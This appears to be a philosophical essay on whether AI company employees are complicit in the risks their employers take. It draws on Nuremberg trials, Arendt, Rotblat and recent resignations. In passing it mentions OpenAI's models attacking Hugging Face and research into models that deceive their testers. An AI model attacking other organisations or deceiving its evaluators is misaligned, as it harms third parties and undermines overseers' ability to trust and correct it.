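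The disagreement about whether the company is acting wrongly is a bigger obstacle. Critics who call an engineer complicit must first show that the company is acting wrongly, and then that the engineer knew this or should have known it. The accusation can't replace either argument. If informed people disagree about the first, the second is hard to establish. (It makes little difference here whether the wrong belongs to the company itself or to its executives, since either could be the principal.)

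A charge of complicity is easiest to defend when it concerns a particular act rather than the whole enterprise. Suppose an AI company hides the results of a failed safety test. That would be wrong on almost any view, including the view that the company ought to be building AI. Employees who helped hide the results would be complicit in that wrong, even if the rest of their work was innocent.

### Many accomplices and no clear principal

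Climate change raises a further problem, because it is hard to say who the principal is. Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, says that there are many accomplices but no principals, or at least no clear ones. Most people in rich countries can't avoid contributing to the harm, since they rely on energy systems they didn't choose. Williams still thinks they are complicit, because taking part in their societies lends moral support to a destructive way of living. He doesn't think guilt or blame is the right response, but he doesn't accept that people are innocent either.

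Large fossil fuel producers are candidates for the role of principal. *Fossil Fuels* (Mintz-Woo 2022) describes research by Richard Heede, who traced 63% of estimated human-caused emissions up to 2010 to 90 such producers. But a producer could reply that it only supplies the fuel and that its customers choose to burn it. The customers could say that they had few alternatives.

*Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (Hormio, 2017) distinguishes members of organisations, such as an oil company's employees, from members of unorganised groups, such as motorists. An employee can have an ordinary participatory intention because her company has goals that she helps pursue, whereas a motorist shares no plan with other motorists. Hormio thinks both can be complicit, but that people in key positions in important organisations bear the most responsibility.

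Kutz tries to include unorganised groups through what he calls quasi-participation. People who don't think of themselves as acting together may look to their victims like individuals who share a way of life and jointly cause harm. Eriksson objects that victims can be wrong about who is harming them. Some might blame consumerism for climate change while others blame an imaginary conspiracy, and Kutz gives no principled way to choose between these explanations.

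An AI engineer is more like the oil company's employee than like the motorist, because her company has a plan and she knows her part in it. But the AI race as a whole is unorganised, since each company is trying to beat the others. If a rival's model causes a catastrophe, she isn't an accomplice to it merely because her company was racing too. There would have to be some further connection, such as the rival using a method she published, or rushing its testing because her company was about to release a model.

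Eriksson ends by arguing that we don't need the concept of complicity. Someone who drives a murderer to his victim's house acts wrongly because the lift makes the death more likely. If an act can't be expected to cause harm, Eriksson sees nothing wrong with it. In either case, a separate duty to avoid complicity adds nothing. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, agrees that causation can account for the standard cases but thinks that some genuine complicity remains.

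This supports the systemic view only if we measure a worker's effect against what would have happened without him, since by that measure a replaceable worker seems not to make any harm more likely. That way of measuring is disputed. Eriksson holds that people can cause a harm jointly, and he defends this against the objection that someone else would have caused it anyway. On his account, the designer helps to cause the deaths from the heaters even though a competitor would have sold the same ones, so getting rid of complicity would not by itself excuse the designer.

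### Complicity and premise 2

A defender of premise 2, the claim that replaceability removes all blame, must reject both Kutz's controversial claim that people can be complicit without causing anything and Gardner's more modest claim that people answer for what they do themselves, even if others would have done the same. Rejecting Gardner's claim is a large concession, because it would mean that the arms dealer owes nobody an explanation as long as he has competitors.

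The amount of blame is a separate matter. Hormio describes complicity as a kind of liability that may be blameworthy, partly blameworthy or merely a reason for agent-regret, which a careful driver might feel after hitting a child who ran into the road. An engineer complicit in her company's wrongs could fall anywhere in that range, but pressure or ignorance would move her towards the lower end because both reduce responsibility in Lepora and Goodin's sense.

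The weaker version of premise 2, that people are less to blame when the harm didn't depend on them, fits Lepora and Goodin's account fairly well, because an essential contribution counts for more than a potentially essential one. But the reduction in blame may be small. If the heater company could never have replaced its designer, his contribution would rise from 0.7 to 1 and his score from 1.3 to 1.6. On these invented figures, being replaceable reduces his blame by less than a fifth, and it doesn't reduce the part that comes from wanting the heaters to sell.

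## Pressure, ignorance and role as excuses

In Lepora and Goodin's formula, being replaceable reduced the heater designer's blame only slightly, whereas halving his responsibility would have halved his blame. The systemic view may therefore have a stronger case if it relies on ordinary excuses rather than replaceability. Competitive industries put people under pressure, give them narrow roles and can keep them from learning what their work does. But the strength of each excuse depends on a person's own circumstances, so none of them can excuse everyone in an industry at once.

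### What counts as duress

Criminal law excuses people who act under duress, but defines duress narrowly. The German code, as the Nuernberg Military Tribunal quoted it in 1948, excused someone who acted under irresistible force or to escape a present danger to his own or a relative's life and limb. The Anglo-American defence of necessity, as the tribunal stated it, applied only if the act avoided a serious and irreparable evil, there was no other adequate way out, and the act wasn't out of proportion to the evil.

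Even a threat of death may not fully excuse a person who takes part in killing. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot hundreds of Muslim men near Srebrenica in 1995 after his superiors told him he would be killed if he refused. In 1997 a United Nations appeals court ruled that duress couldn't fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, though it could reduce his sentence. *Duress Demanding and Proportionality*, a law article about the case, argues that killing under duress is still wrong, but that duress should exempt the person from responsibility.

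Antonio Cassese, one of the judges who dissented, thought it could matter that others would have shot the same men anyway. If Erdemović had refused, he would have died without saving anybody. So being replaceable can strengthen a person's excuse when refusing would mean a terrible sacrifice. It strengthens the excuse much less for an engineer who can refuse by taking another job.

Losing a livelihood is a serious hardship, but it falls well short of duress. Ben had worked in oil and gas for over ten years when VICE interviewed him. He was ashamed of his work and had tried to move into another industry, but his experience counted for nothing there, and he ended up back in oil and gas.

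Suppose leaving would cut Ben's pay from £45,500, the average for his field, to £25,000, and an AI researcher's from £1 million to £200,000. She would lose far more money and a larger share of her income, but she would still be very well paid, while he might lose his home. Pressure excuses people when the right choice would require a greater sacrifice than anyone could fairly ask of them, and that depends mainly on what they would have left. As Schultz argues in *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, people who say they need an unethical job have usually just found that it pays best.

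### The industrialists at Nuremberg

American military tribunals had to decide how far pressure excuses businessmen when trying the heads of the German steelmaker Flick, chemical company IG Farben and arms maker Krupp in 1947 and 1948. All three companies had used forced labourers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. The defendants said that the state had set their production quotas, allocated the workers and would have punished them severely for refusing.

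The Flick tribunal accepted this plea from four of the six defendants. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records the tribunal's finding that the secret police were ready to punish anyone who obstructed the war economy. But the tribunal rejected the plea from Friedrich Flick and his colleague Bernard Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a bigger order for freight cars than the state required, and had helped obtain Russian prisoners to build them.

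The Nuernberg Military Tribunal in the Farben case concluded from this that, as a general rule, an order excuses someone only if it leaves him no moral choice (*Law Reports Vol 10*). It doesn't excuse him if he was responsible for the order, went beyond it or acted on his own initiative. The tribunal convicted five directors of using slave labour and acquitted the others on that charge. Judge Paul Hebert dissented. He thought this too lenient, because the directors had cooperated willingly and people with their influence could have avoided much of what they did.

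The Krupp tribunal rejected the plea and convicted eleven of the twelve defendants of using forced labour. *The Krupp Trial* reports that it found the firm had an "ardent desire" for such workers, so the state had not forced the defendants to act against their will. The plea also failed because the harm they risked by refusing was out of proportion to the harm they did. Alfried Krupp would probably have lost his plant at worst, and his managers their jobs. One of the defence's own documents showed that the High Command had merely dismissed a general who refused to deport French workers. The tribunal added that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they had exposed to starvation and air raids.

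These tests depend on how much the person had to lose and whether he did more than the pressure required, not on whether another industrialist would have used the same workers. AI executives are taking a disputed risk, which is very different from enslaving people, but the same tests apply to their excuses. An executive who shortens testing to match a rival's release date can plead some pressure, but that pressure doesn't excuse shortening it further in the hope of winning outright. A founder can't easily plead the pressure of a race that his own company intensified, and a mortgage is a weak excuse for a researcher who took it on to buy an enormous house after joining.

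The industrialists' punishments didn't last. Flick received seven years and Krupp twelve, but in 1951 John McCloy, the American High Commissioner for Germany, cut the sentences of nearly all the Krupp prisoners to time served. He also returned Krupp's property, according to Vanderbilt University's *The United States of America vs. Alfried Felix Alwyn Krupp*. Flick became the richest person in West Germany, and Fritz ter Meer, one of the five Farben directors, became chairman of the chemical company Bayer, according to History Hit's *8 Convicted Nazi War Criminals Who Got Off Easy*. William Wilkins, a judge in the Krupp case, attributed McCloy's decision to political expediency. West Germany was then preparing to rearm with American support, so the releases are poor evidence that the judges were wrong about the excuses.

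### Cogs in a machine

When Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961, his defence portrayed him as a small cog in a machine. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, answered this argument in a 1964 essay, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*.

Arendt accepts something close to premise 1. Anyone who describes how a bureaucracy works has to treat its staff as replaceable, and she agrees that somebody else could and would have done what the defendants did. But she thinks this is relevant only to judging the system. A court must decide whether a particular person committed a crime, and it can ask a man who says he was only a cog why he became one or stayed one.

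The question of why someone became a cog is worth asking outside court too, so the argument doesn't depend on courts being right to disregard the system. A structural explanation may account for why a post exists and what anyone in it will do, but it usually doesn't explain why a particular person stayed when she was free to leave.

Arendt would treat the system as courts treat poverty, as a circumstance that mitigates a crime without excusing it. She also distinguishes strictly between temptation and force. She quotes the writer Mary McCarthy, who said that a gunman who orders you to kill your friend or die is merely tempting you. This seems too harsh on the person being threatened, who Arendt concedes may have a legal excuse, but a large salary is plainly a temptation.

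People also describe their roles narrowly. Katie, who manages a programme for nuclear submarines, told VICE that she doesn't build the warheads, only works on the submarines that carry them. This is true, so she may contribute less to the danger than a warhead designer does. Arendt would still ask her why she supports the programme. In Arendt's view, adults who say they obeyed an organisation really supported it, because no leader can accomplish anything alone.

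Many German officials claimed after the war that they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Arendt replies that people who choose a lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. Officials accepted each new measure against the Jews on the grounds that refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible. The inspector at the heater company really does save lives, so staying may be right for her, but the officials' example is a good reason for her to decide in advance what would make her leave.

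Arendt accepts powerlessness as an excuse for doing nothing to stop the regime, but only from people who withdrew from public life. She doesn't accept it from officials who felt powerless and carried on working.

### Not knowing, and not wanting to know

Some workers have the excuse of ignorance. Schultz mentions a chef at an aerospace company, who probably doesn't know in detail what the company makes.

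It is harder to judge someone who knows the facts but doesn't see that her work is wrong. Gideon Rosen argued in papers from 2003 and 2004 that moral ignorance usually excuses people. He holds that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. That requires an earlier failure, such as not thinking hard enough about her work. But if she didn't realise at the time that she ought to think harder, she is to blame for that failure only if she is to blame for not realising it, and so on. The regress stops only at a moment when she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway. Such moments may be rare and are hard to identify, so Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

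William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the regress can stop sooner. A ruthless businessman may sincerely believe that his methods are fair, and may never have done anything he thought was wrong. FitzPatrick would still blame him if he had the ability and opportunity to learn better but didn't because he was arrogant, lazy or contemptuous of his critics.

Rosen's argument seems to excuse Eichmann if he never knowingly did wrong, which is very hard to accept. According to Arendt, Nazi law had so reversed ordinary morality that he thought the orders of autumn 1944 to *stop* the deportations were the clearly unlawful ones. Arendt adds that the Germans who refused to take part had no better system of values than their neighbours. They simply asked themselves whether they could live with having done such things. If ordinary people could ask that under Hitler, employees at an AI company can ask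 it too, especially when critics and some of their colleagues keep raising it.

A person is wilfully ignorant if she suspects that something is wrong, could easily find out, and avoids doing so so that she can carry on. An engineer might skip every internal talk about dangerous behaviour in her company's models because she would rather not worry. Courts often treat this kind of ignorance as knowledge, because the person chose it.

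A worker's duty to check for risks depends partly on how many people her work could hurt. Du Buisson (2022), in *How Should Career Choice Ethics Address Ignorance-Related Harms?*, estimates the harm that privileged people do through ignorance by multiplying its severity by the number of people their careers affect. Her subject is ignorance of other people's social circumstances, but the same reasoning applies to ignorance of technical risks, and it implies a demanding duty for people whose work may endanger everyone.

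### When experts disagree

Most people who avoid an unwelcome conclusion do so unintentionally. In motivated reasoning, what a person wants to be true influences how she weighs the evidence, often without her noticing. In an experiment that Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 1995, students read the evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and bargained over a settlement. Those who knew which side they were on before reading the evidence disagreed much more about what a judge would award than those who found out afterwards. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has described a similar bias in his past thinking about AI's dangers.

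Motivated reasoning makes it harder to judge an employee who accepts a low estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other half at 0.1%. An employee with no reason to trust either half more should put it at about 5%. To reach 1%, she would have to be about 91% confident that the optimists are right. Bridge engineers generally aim to keep the chance of serious failure below 0.001%, a thousandth of even that lower estimate. So expert disagreement doesn't entitle her to act as though the lowest estimate were true.

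An employee who sides with the optimists about her industry's risks may have good technical reasons, and her salary doesn't show that the optimists are wrong. Critics can be biased too, since withdrawing a warning that made them famous would be embarrassing. But her salary gives her a reason to check her own judgment for bias. She can ask what she believed before the company offered her the job, whether experts with no money at stake agree with her, and whether she would accept the same reasoning from a scientist at a tobacco company.

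If her estimate passes these checks, she has a substantial excuse even if it turns out to be wrong. If she adopted it around the time she signed her contract and has avoided the opposing arguments ever since, she has little more excuse than someone who is wilfully ignorant. She is still less to blame than a colleague who believes the high estimate and keeps working, because the colleague knowingly takes the larger risk.

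### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War because Germany might build one first. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes him as saying he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using a bomb. He never thought the Allies should use theirs, even against Germany.

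In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this was a betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day in the fight against Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he foresaw an arms race between East and West.

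According to *Joseph Rotblat*, a biography, Rotblat stayed at first because he worried that the Germans might find a shortcut to the bomb, though the Americans' slow progress made a German win seem unlikely. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could easily disprove the rest. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and a box with all his research notes and letters disappeared on the way. He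 spent the rest of his career in medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss the nuclear danger, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Rotblat later described why other scientists who had joined mainly because of Germany stayed on the project. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Others believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

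Only the argument about Japan is a full justification, because if it was correct, finishing the bomb was right. Curiosity explains why people stayed but doesn't justify or excuse their staying. The belief that the debate could wait might have justified staying if the scientists had still been able to influence the decision after the test, but by then they had given the government what it needed. Fear for one's career is an excuse, though a weak one compared with a threat to life. The scientists who left the decision to others were using their role as an excuse, and Arendt would ask them why they gave their support.

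In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. His departure shows that a scientist could leave, and the consequences for him were some harassment and the loss of a box of papers. Anyone who stayed and later claimed to have had no choice was therefore probably wrong. Rotblat's departure also supports premise 1, because the project finished the bomb without him.

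But his example doesn't show that those who stayed were to blame. Someone who sincerely believed the argument about Japan had a reason to continue that Rotblat lacked. It also doesn't show that his colleagues rejected his reasons, since he wasn't allowed to explain them. Most of what we know about their motives comes from his memory, forty years later, of what they told him. He didn't claim to be a better person, and wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

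### An oil-rig worker, a tobacco chemist and an AI researcher

Three hypothetical workers could each be replaced within a month. The first works on an oil rig, has two children and knows no other trade. The second is a chemist at a tobacco company in the 1960s. She has seen data showing that cigarettes cause cancer, while her company tells the public that nobody knows whether they do. The third is an AI researcher who has job offers from several universities and software companies. Executives at the researcher's current company say that AI might cause human extinction.

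If replaceability removed all blame, as premise 2 claims, these three would be equally innocent. Their excuses are in fact very different.

The rig worker has the strongest case for pressure as an excuse. Nobody is threatening his life, so he isn't under duress, but his family could lose their home if he quit. The chemist could probably find work at another chemical company, perhaps for less money. The researcher could quit tomorrow and remain well off.

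The rig worker knows that burning oil warms the planet, so he can't plead ignorance. But he contributes only a little to a product that people still depend on, and he doesn't deceive anyone. Schultz thinks it can be acceptable to sell cigarettes to people who understand the risks. The chemist's company is hiding what she knows about the risks, so its customers don't understand them. If she helps to hide it, she can't plead ignorance either, and she can hardly use her role as an excuse when that role includes the deception.

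The researcher's company is more honest than the chemist's, and the harm is less certain. If the researcher has examined the evidence carefully and thinks the danger is tiny, she is less to blame than the chemist, who knows her product is killing people. However, the researcher can't say that nobody warned her, and unlike informed smokers, the people she endangers never chose the risk.

If the researcher agrees with her executives about the danger and stays for the money or the interesting work, she has almost no excuse. She isn't under much pressure, she knows what might happen, and she chose her role over several others. To defend herself she would need a justification, such as good evidence that her work makes the catastrophe less likely.

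## Whether it is wrong to work for a frontier AI developer

People who urge AI researchers to quit doubt that the work makes a catastrophe less likely. Those who defend staying mostly defend particular jobs. Others think the work needs no defence, because the danger is tiny or the benefits outweigh it.

### Reasons to leave

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble", which should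 require extraordinary confidence that there is no better way.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still holds equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. His complaint is therefore about where the race is heading, and would apply even to a company that followed all its own rules.

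Coxon also described why his colleagues stayed. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) quotes him in *Time* magazine describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation". People had accepted that the race was happening, so they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Many of them seem to have agreed with him. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that after he resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said in public what they had all been saying.

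Coxon is more hopeful. In his resignation thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he argued that incidents such as OpenAI's models attacking the AI company Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. If he is right, his colleagues' fatalism is partly self-fulfilling, because people who think the race can't be stopped won't press their employers for an agreement.

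Yoshua Bengio addressed his October 2026 appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he wasn't judging people who stay at frontier AI companies, and that they have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks safety efforts inside the companies aren't slowing the race enough. He also rejects the argument that a company must win because its rivals would be less careful, since he thinks no company is ready to build AI safely.

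Bengio concludes that people who truly prioritise safety should leave. This implies that anyone who stays cares more about something else, which seems too strong, since two people can both put safety first and disagree about where they would do most for it. He also has an interest in the answer, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Still, Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which makes it harder for a safety researcher to claim that she has nowhere else to work.

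In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains that he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. He believes that competition pushes every frontier company to put too little into safety.

Some critics advise engineers against any job at these companies, including jobs in safety. They accept that a safety researcher can refuse to work on making models more powerful, but they worry that companies favour the safety work that helps them sell their models or build bigger ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce answers they rate highly. Researchers developed this method partly to make models do what people want, and it also turned chatbots into a popular product. A test for dangerous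 abilities can also give the people building the next model a score to beat. The critics add that safety research makes continued development look more responsible than it is.

These critics also doubt that one more safety researcher would improve the odds much. They may be right, but then one more would also do little to speed up development or improve the company's reputation. Their argument is stronger as a criticism of what whole safety teams do than as a reason for any one member to resign.

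### Reasons to stay

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), 80,000 Hours advises that some jobs at these companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk from AI, while others may be extremely harmful. It recommends considering jobs in safety research, governance, information security and the design of safety policies. People in these jobs can study the most capable models and work directly with the people who build them.

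A careful company can also influence its rivals. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which set out safety measures for increasingly capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year. This is an achievement, but a framework reduces the risk only if the company follows it even when that means delaying a model it wants to release.

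Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. Nolan reports that he added that Anthropic has no plan yet for making sure superintelligence does what people intend, and isn't clearly on track to get one. According to Financial Express, he also said that the company is "trying its best" and that the risk from present models is low. He worries about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent.

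These beliefs could support either decision. If nobody has a plan, the head of alignment science at a leading company may be as well placed as anyone to find one, and he has some time to do so if present models are fairly safe. But if Anthropic would build superintelligence even without a plan, his team might mostly make people feel better about that. Much depends on whether the company would stop if his team told it to.

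The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He says he isn't confident Anthropic is the best place for him, but thinks it plausible enough to be worth finding out. That attitude is sensible in someone who would notice if the job turned out not to be the best place for them. But 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can change a person's mind for reasons that person wouldn't endorse, and that high pay keeps some people in jobs after they think they should leave.

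Money may bias employees' judgment less than other influences do. Drake Thomas, who works on the first stage of training models at Anthropic, has made a binding pledge to give half his shares to charity. He thinks their value has a tiny effect on his judgment compared with his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of being in the know. If that is typical, giving her money away isn't enough to make an employee impartial. Regularly discussing her reasons for working there with people outside the industry who disagree with her would help more.

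Another argument for staying concerns who would replace the people who quit. *Do you work at an AI lab?* is an online plea for staff to quit. One reader, who thought AI would probably kill everyone, replied that each person's replacement would be almost as good at making AI more powerful but would care far less about the danger. On this view, worried staff should stay until there are enough of them to press for a pause.

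This argument is better than the one that a replacement would do exactly the same work, because it implies that staying makes a difference. But it works only if worried people act differently from unworried ones. In the comments on Eevee (2023), *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Søren Elverlin recalls meeting an Anthropic developer who put the chance of doom at 50%, but was working on making AI more capable and didn't seem to have thought much about safety. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a person's fears may have little effect on her work. Someone who is waiting for the right moment to act also needs to decide how she will recognise it, because the danger could grow steadily without any obvious turning point.

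### Is there anything to justify?

Anyone who thinks the danger is negligible can treat a job at an AI company like any other technology job, but few of the best-known sceptics put the risk at zero. A reader of Nate Soares's essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* calls Quintin Pope one of the most notorious sceptics and recalls that he put the chance of doom at around 1%. Even 1% is a serious risk when everyone's life is at stake, so people with that estimate need to argue that the benefits are worth it.

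Perhaps the most ambitious argument of this kind is that AI could end ageing and disease. The discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* includes an estimate that about 8% of the people alive today, or 650 million, will die within ten years. If safe superintelligence would prevent all such deaths from the day it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 65 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

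Even on these assumptions, which strongly favour speed, slowing down could easily be right. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay would be justified if it cut that risk by only about a twelfth. A ten-year delay would have to cut it to 2%, which is much harder. If future generations count too, longer delays become far easier to justify, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

The argument also treats humanity as one person deciding whether to gamble. An 85-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a 10% risk of death for a chance at a cure next year, but a healthy ten-year-old has little to gain from the same cure coming a year earlier and a great deal to lose. AI companies are taking the risk on behalf of both, without the consent of either.

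So an engineer who believes in AI's benefits has a reason to want it eventually, but not necessarily to help build it at the current speed.

### What the job involves

People who work for a frontier AI developer do very different jobs. The moral differences between these jobs depend on what each one contributes, who would otherwise do it and what the person doing it knows.

*Capabilities work* contributes most directly to the danger. 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding jobs that mainly speed up progress towards AI that could transform the world, though it allows exceptions. It says that training larger models on more data probably speeds up progress most, and that later work, such as adapting a model for a particular use, matters less. This distinction has become less useful since 2024, because companies now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after the initial training. Coxon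 asked researchers to imagine the next few years, and gave the example of starting a superintelligent reinforcement-learning run without properly understanding the model's mind.

The best researchers are hard to replace, and they know more than almost anyone about how fast the models are improving. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. So the people who contribute most are usually the least able to plead ignorance of the risks.

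Staff at frontier AI developers mainly defend their work by arguing that the world is safer with their own company in front. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin writes that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic for this reason. He thinks they may be mistaken about their employer, which he accuses of lobbying against regulation, and points out that OpenAI once attracted talented staff by being a non-profit. Thomas considers it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders are deceiving their staff about their aims. He is more worried that well-meaning leaders could have biased beliefs or fail to think through their actions. Either way, researchers who rely on this defence have to keep checking how the company behaves, not just how their own project is going. Staff at several companies believe that theirs is the most responsible, and at most one of these groups can be right.

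Jobs described as *safety work* can differ in purpose and effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in reply to Eevee that a company can easily call a job "AI safety" when its main purpose is to make money. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces the risk overall even if it also speeds up the field, but says that people disagree strongly about which research has that effect.

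A researcher deciding whether to stay in her job can ask whether the company would want her results if it cared only about profit. If she is making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, the company would want her results and would quickly replace her if she left. If she is looking for evidence that a model deceives its testers, the company has less commercial reason to want that evidence, and a less determined replacement might not find it. In that case she has a good reason to stay, provided the company acts on what she finds.

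*Policy work* includes writing the rules for when a company may release a model and dealing with governments. Someone who writes strict rules and gets executives to follow them could reduce the risk more than most researchers. If she left, her replacement might write vaguer rules that never delay a release. But a colleague with a similar job title might spend his time persuading legislators to weaken a safety bill, which would make him harder to defend than many engineers. Policy staff can't easily claim ignorance, because their job is to know what the company has promised and whether it is keeping those promises.

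*Security work* is the easiest to defend. Security staff try to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers set during training that anyone would need to run the model. A thief with the weights could use the model without the company's safeguards. A person can think that nobody should have built a dangerous model and still want somebody competent to guard it, much as an opponent of nuclear weapons can want good locks on the warheads. Security also protects the company's profits, so security staff help it compete. But a less competent replacement could leave the weights exposed to people far less careful than the company.

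*Support work* ranges from catering to recruitment. According to 80,000 Hours, most jobs at these companies, including those in marketing, design and communications, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI progress. A cook contributes very little to this, while a recruiter who persuades twenty excellent researchers to join might contribute more than any one of them. Recruiters may know little about the technology, but if they tell candidates that the company puts safety first, they ought to find out whether it does.

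### Do AI workers deserve stigma?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), urged people to say what they really believe about the dangers of AI in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, June 2025). The essay set off an argument on LessWrong about how to treat the people building AI. Geoffrey Miller wanted critics to condemn and ostracise AI workers as evil, and later to offer them a way back if they exposed what their employers were doing.

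In the comments on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Thomas objected that working at an AI company takes less of a moral failure than working at a tobacco company, even if the effects can be much worse. Miller replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill 8 billion. On his figures, extinction would equal a thousand years of tobacco deaths, so even a 1% chance of extinction would be as bad as ten years of tobacco deaths.

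Thomas accepted that a typical AI job has worse expected consequences. He agreed that someone who shared Miller's beliefs and took such a job anyway would show worse character than a tobacco worker. But he pointed out that many AI workers don't share those beliefs. He compared them with people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, whom he didn't consider unusually evil.

Another reader answered that people can be responsible for harm they didn't expect, such as the staff of a company that turns out to be a fraud. Thomas then conceded that it was reasonable to accuse many AI workers of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious failing. He still thought most people would fail in the same way. The reply was that most people don't seek jobs with so much power over others, and that people who seek such jobs have a duty to use that power well.

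Negligence is a fair charge against someone who has heard the warnings and never properly thought about them. It doesn't fit people who knowingly take the risk, but they are reckless if they have no adequate justification, which is usually worse. Thomas works on capabilities because he thinks this lowers the overall risk of extinction, and he put the chance that he was making a horrible mistake at about 25%. If he is three times as likely to be helping as harming, the expected harm equals the expected good when the harm he would do if wrong is three times the good he would do if right. If the harm would be ten times the good, the gamble is bad, even though he is probably right.

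A reader with the username TsviBT argued that critics could tell a researcher that her work is evil, or that she will be responsible for the consequences if she ignores expert warnings. But they shouldn't call her an evil person, because that makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Miller replied that ten years of polite conversation hadn't worked, and that the wrong was very much an individual one because companies were paying people so much that they ignored their own qualms.

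Miller is right that high pay doesn't excuse anyone, but neither does TsviBT's proposal. If the work is wrong, and a researcher knows it and could easily leave, she is to blame for doing it, and critics can tell her so. They have less reason to say it to a careful sceptic, or to someone whose job actually reduces the danger.

### Would stigma work?

Even if AI workers deserve stigma, imposing it could be a bad idea, and Miller's case for stigma relies partly on its effects. He argued that stigma helped the movements against slavery, landmines and biological weapons succeed. He also thought regulation depends on stigma, because police and other officials won't use force against AI developers unless they believe the rules are morally right.

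These examples mostly concern stigma against a practice or a weapon. A reader whom Miller called Knight pointed out that campaigns against harmful technologies have usually targeted companies, chief executives and politicians, so attacking researchers is largely untested. Knight also thought that stigma backfires when most people don't yet share the moral view behind it, as when militant vegans call meat-eaters murderers. Another reader replied that the vegans' accusation insults most of the public, whereas very few people build AI.

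Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, was one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise. Barak said he did the job because he took the risk seriously, and he doubted that stigma would work. Comparisons with Adolf Eichmann in the same discussion made him less willing to talk to the people making them. One person's reaction can't show whether stigma works, and it might still discourage students from applying even if it only annoys existing staff. But it is worrying that the tactic antagonised someone who wanted to reduce the danger.

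Stigma might also change who works in the industry, since it would probably deter people who care what others think of their morals and leave the companies with staff who care less. That might be acceptable for capabilities work, where a shortage of talented people would slow the company down. It would be much worse for safety or security work, where a company with fewer conscientious people could be more dangerous. Critics who want to use stigma should therefore direct it at particular kinds of work. They would have to judge the work itself rather than the job title, since Habryka's warning about mislabelled safety jobs suggests that companies could otherwise avoid the stigma by renaming teams.

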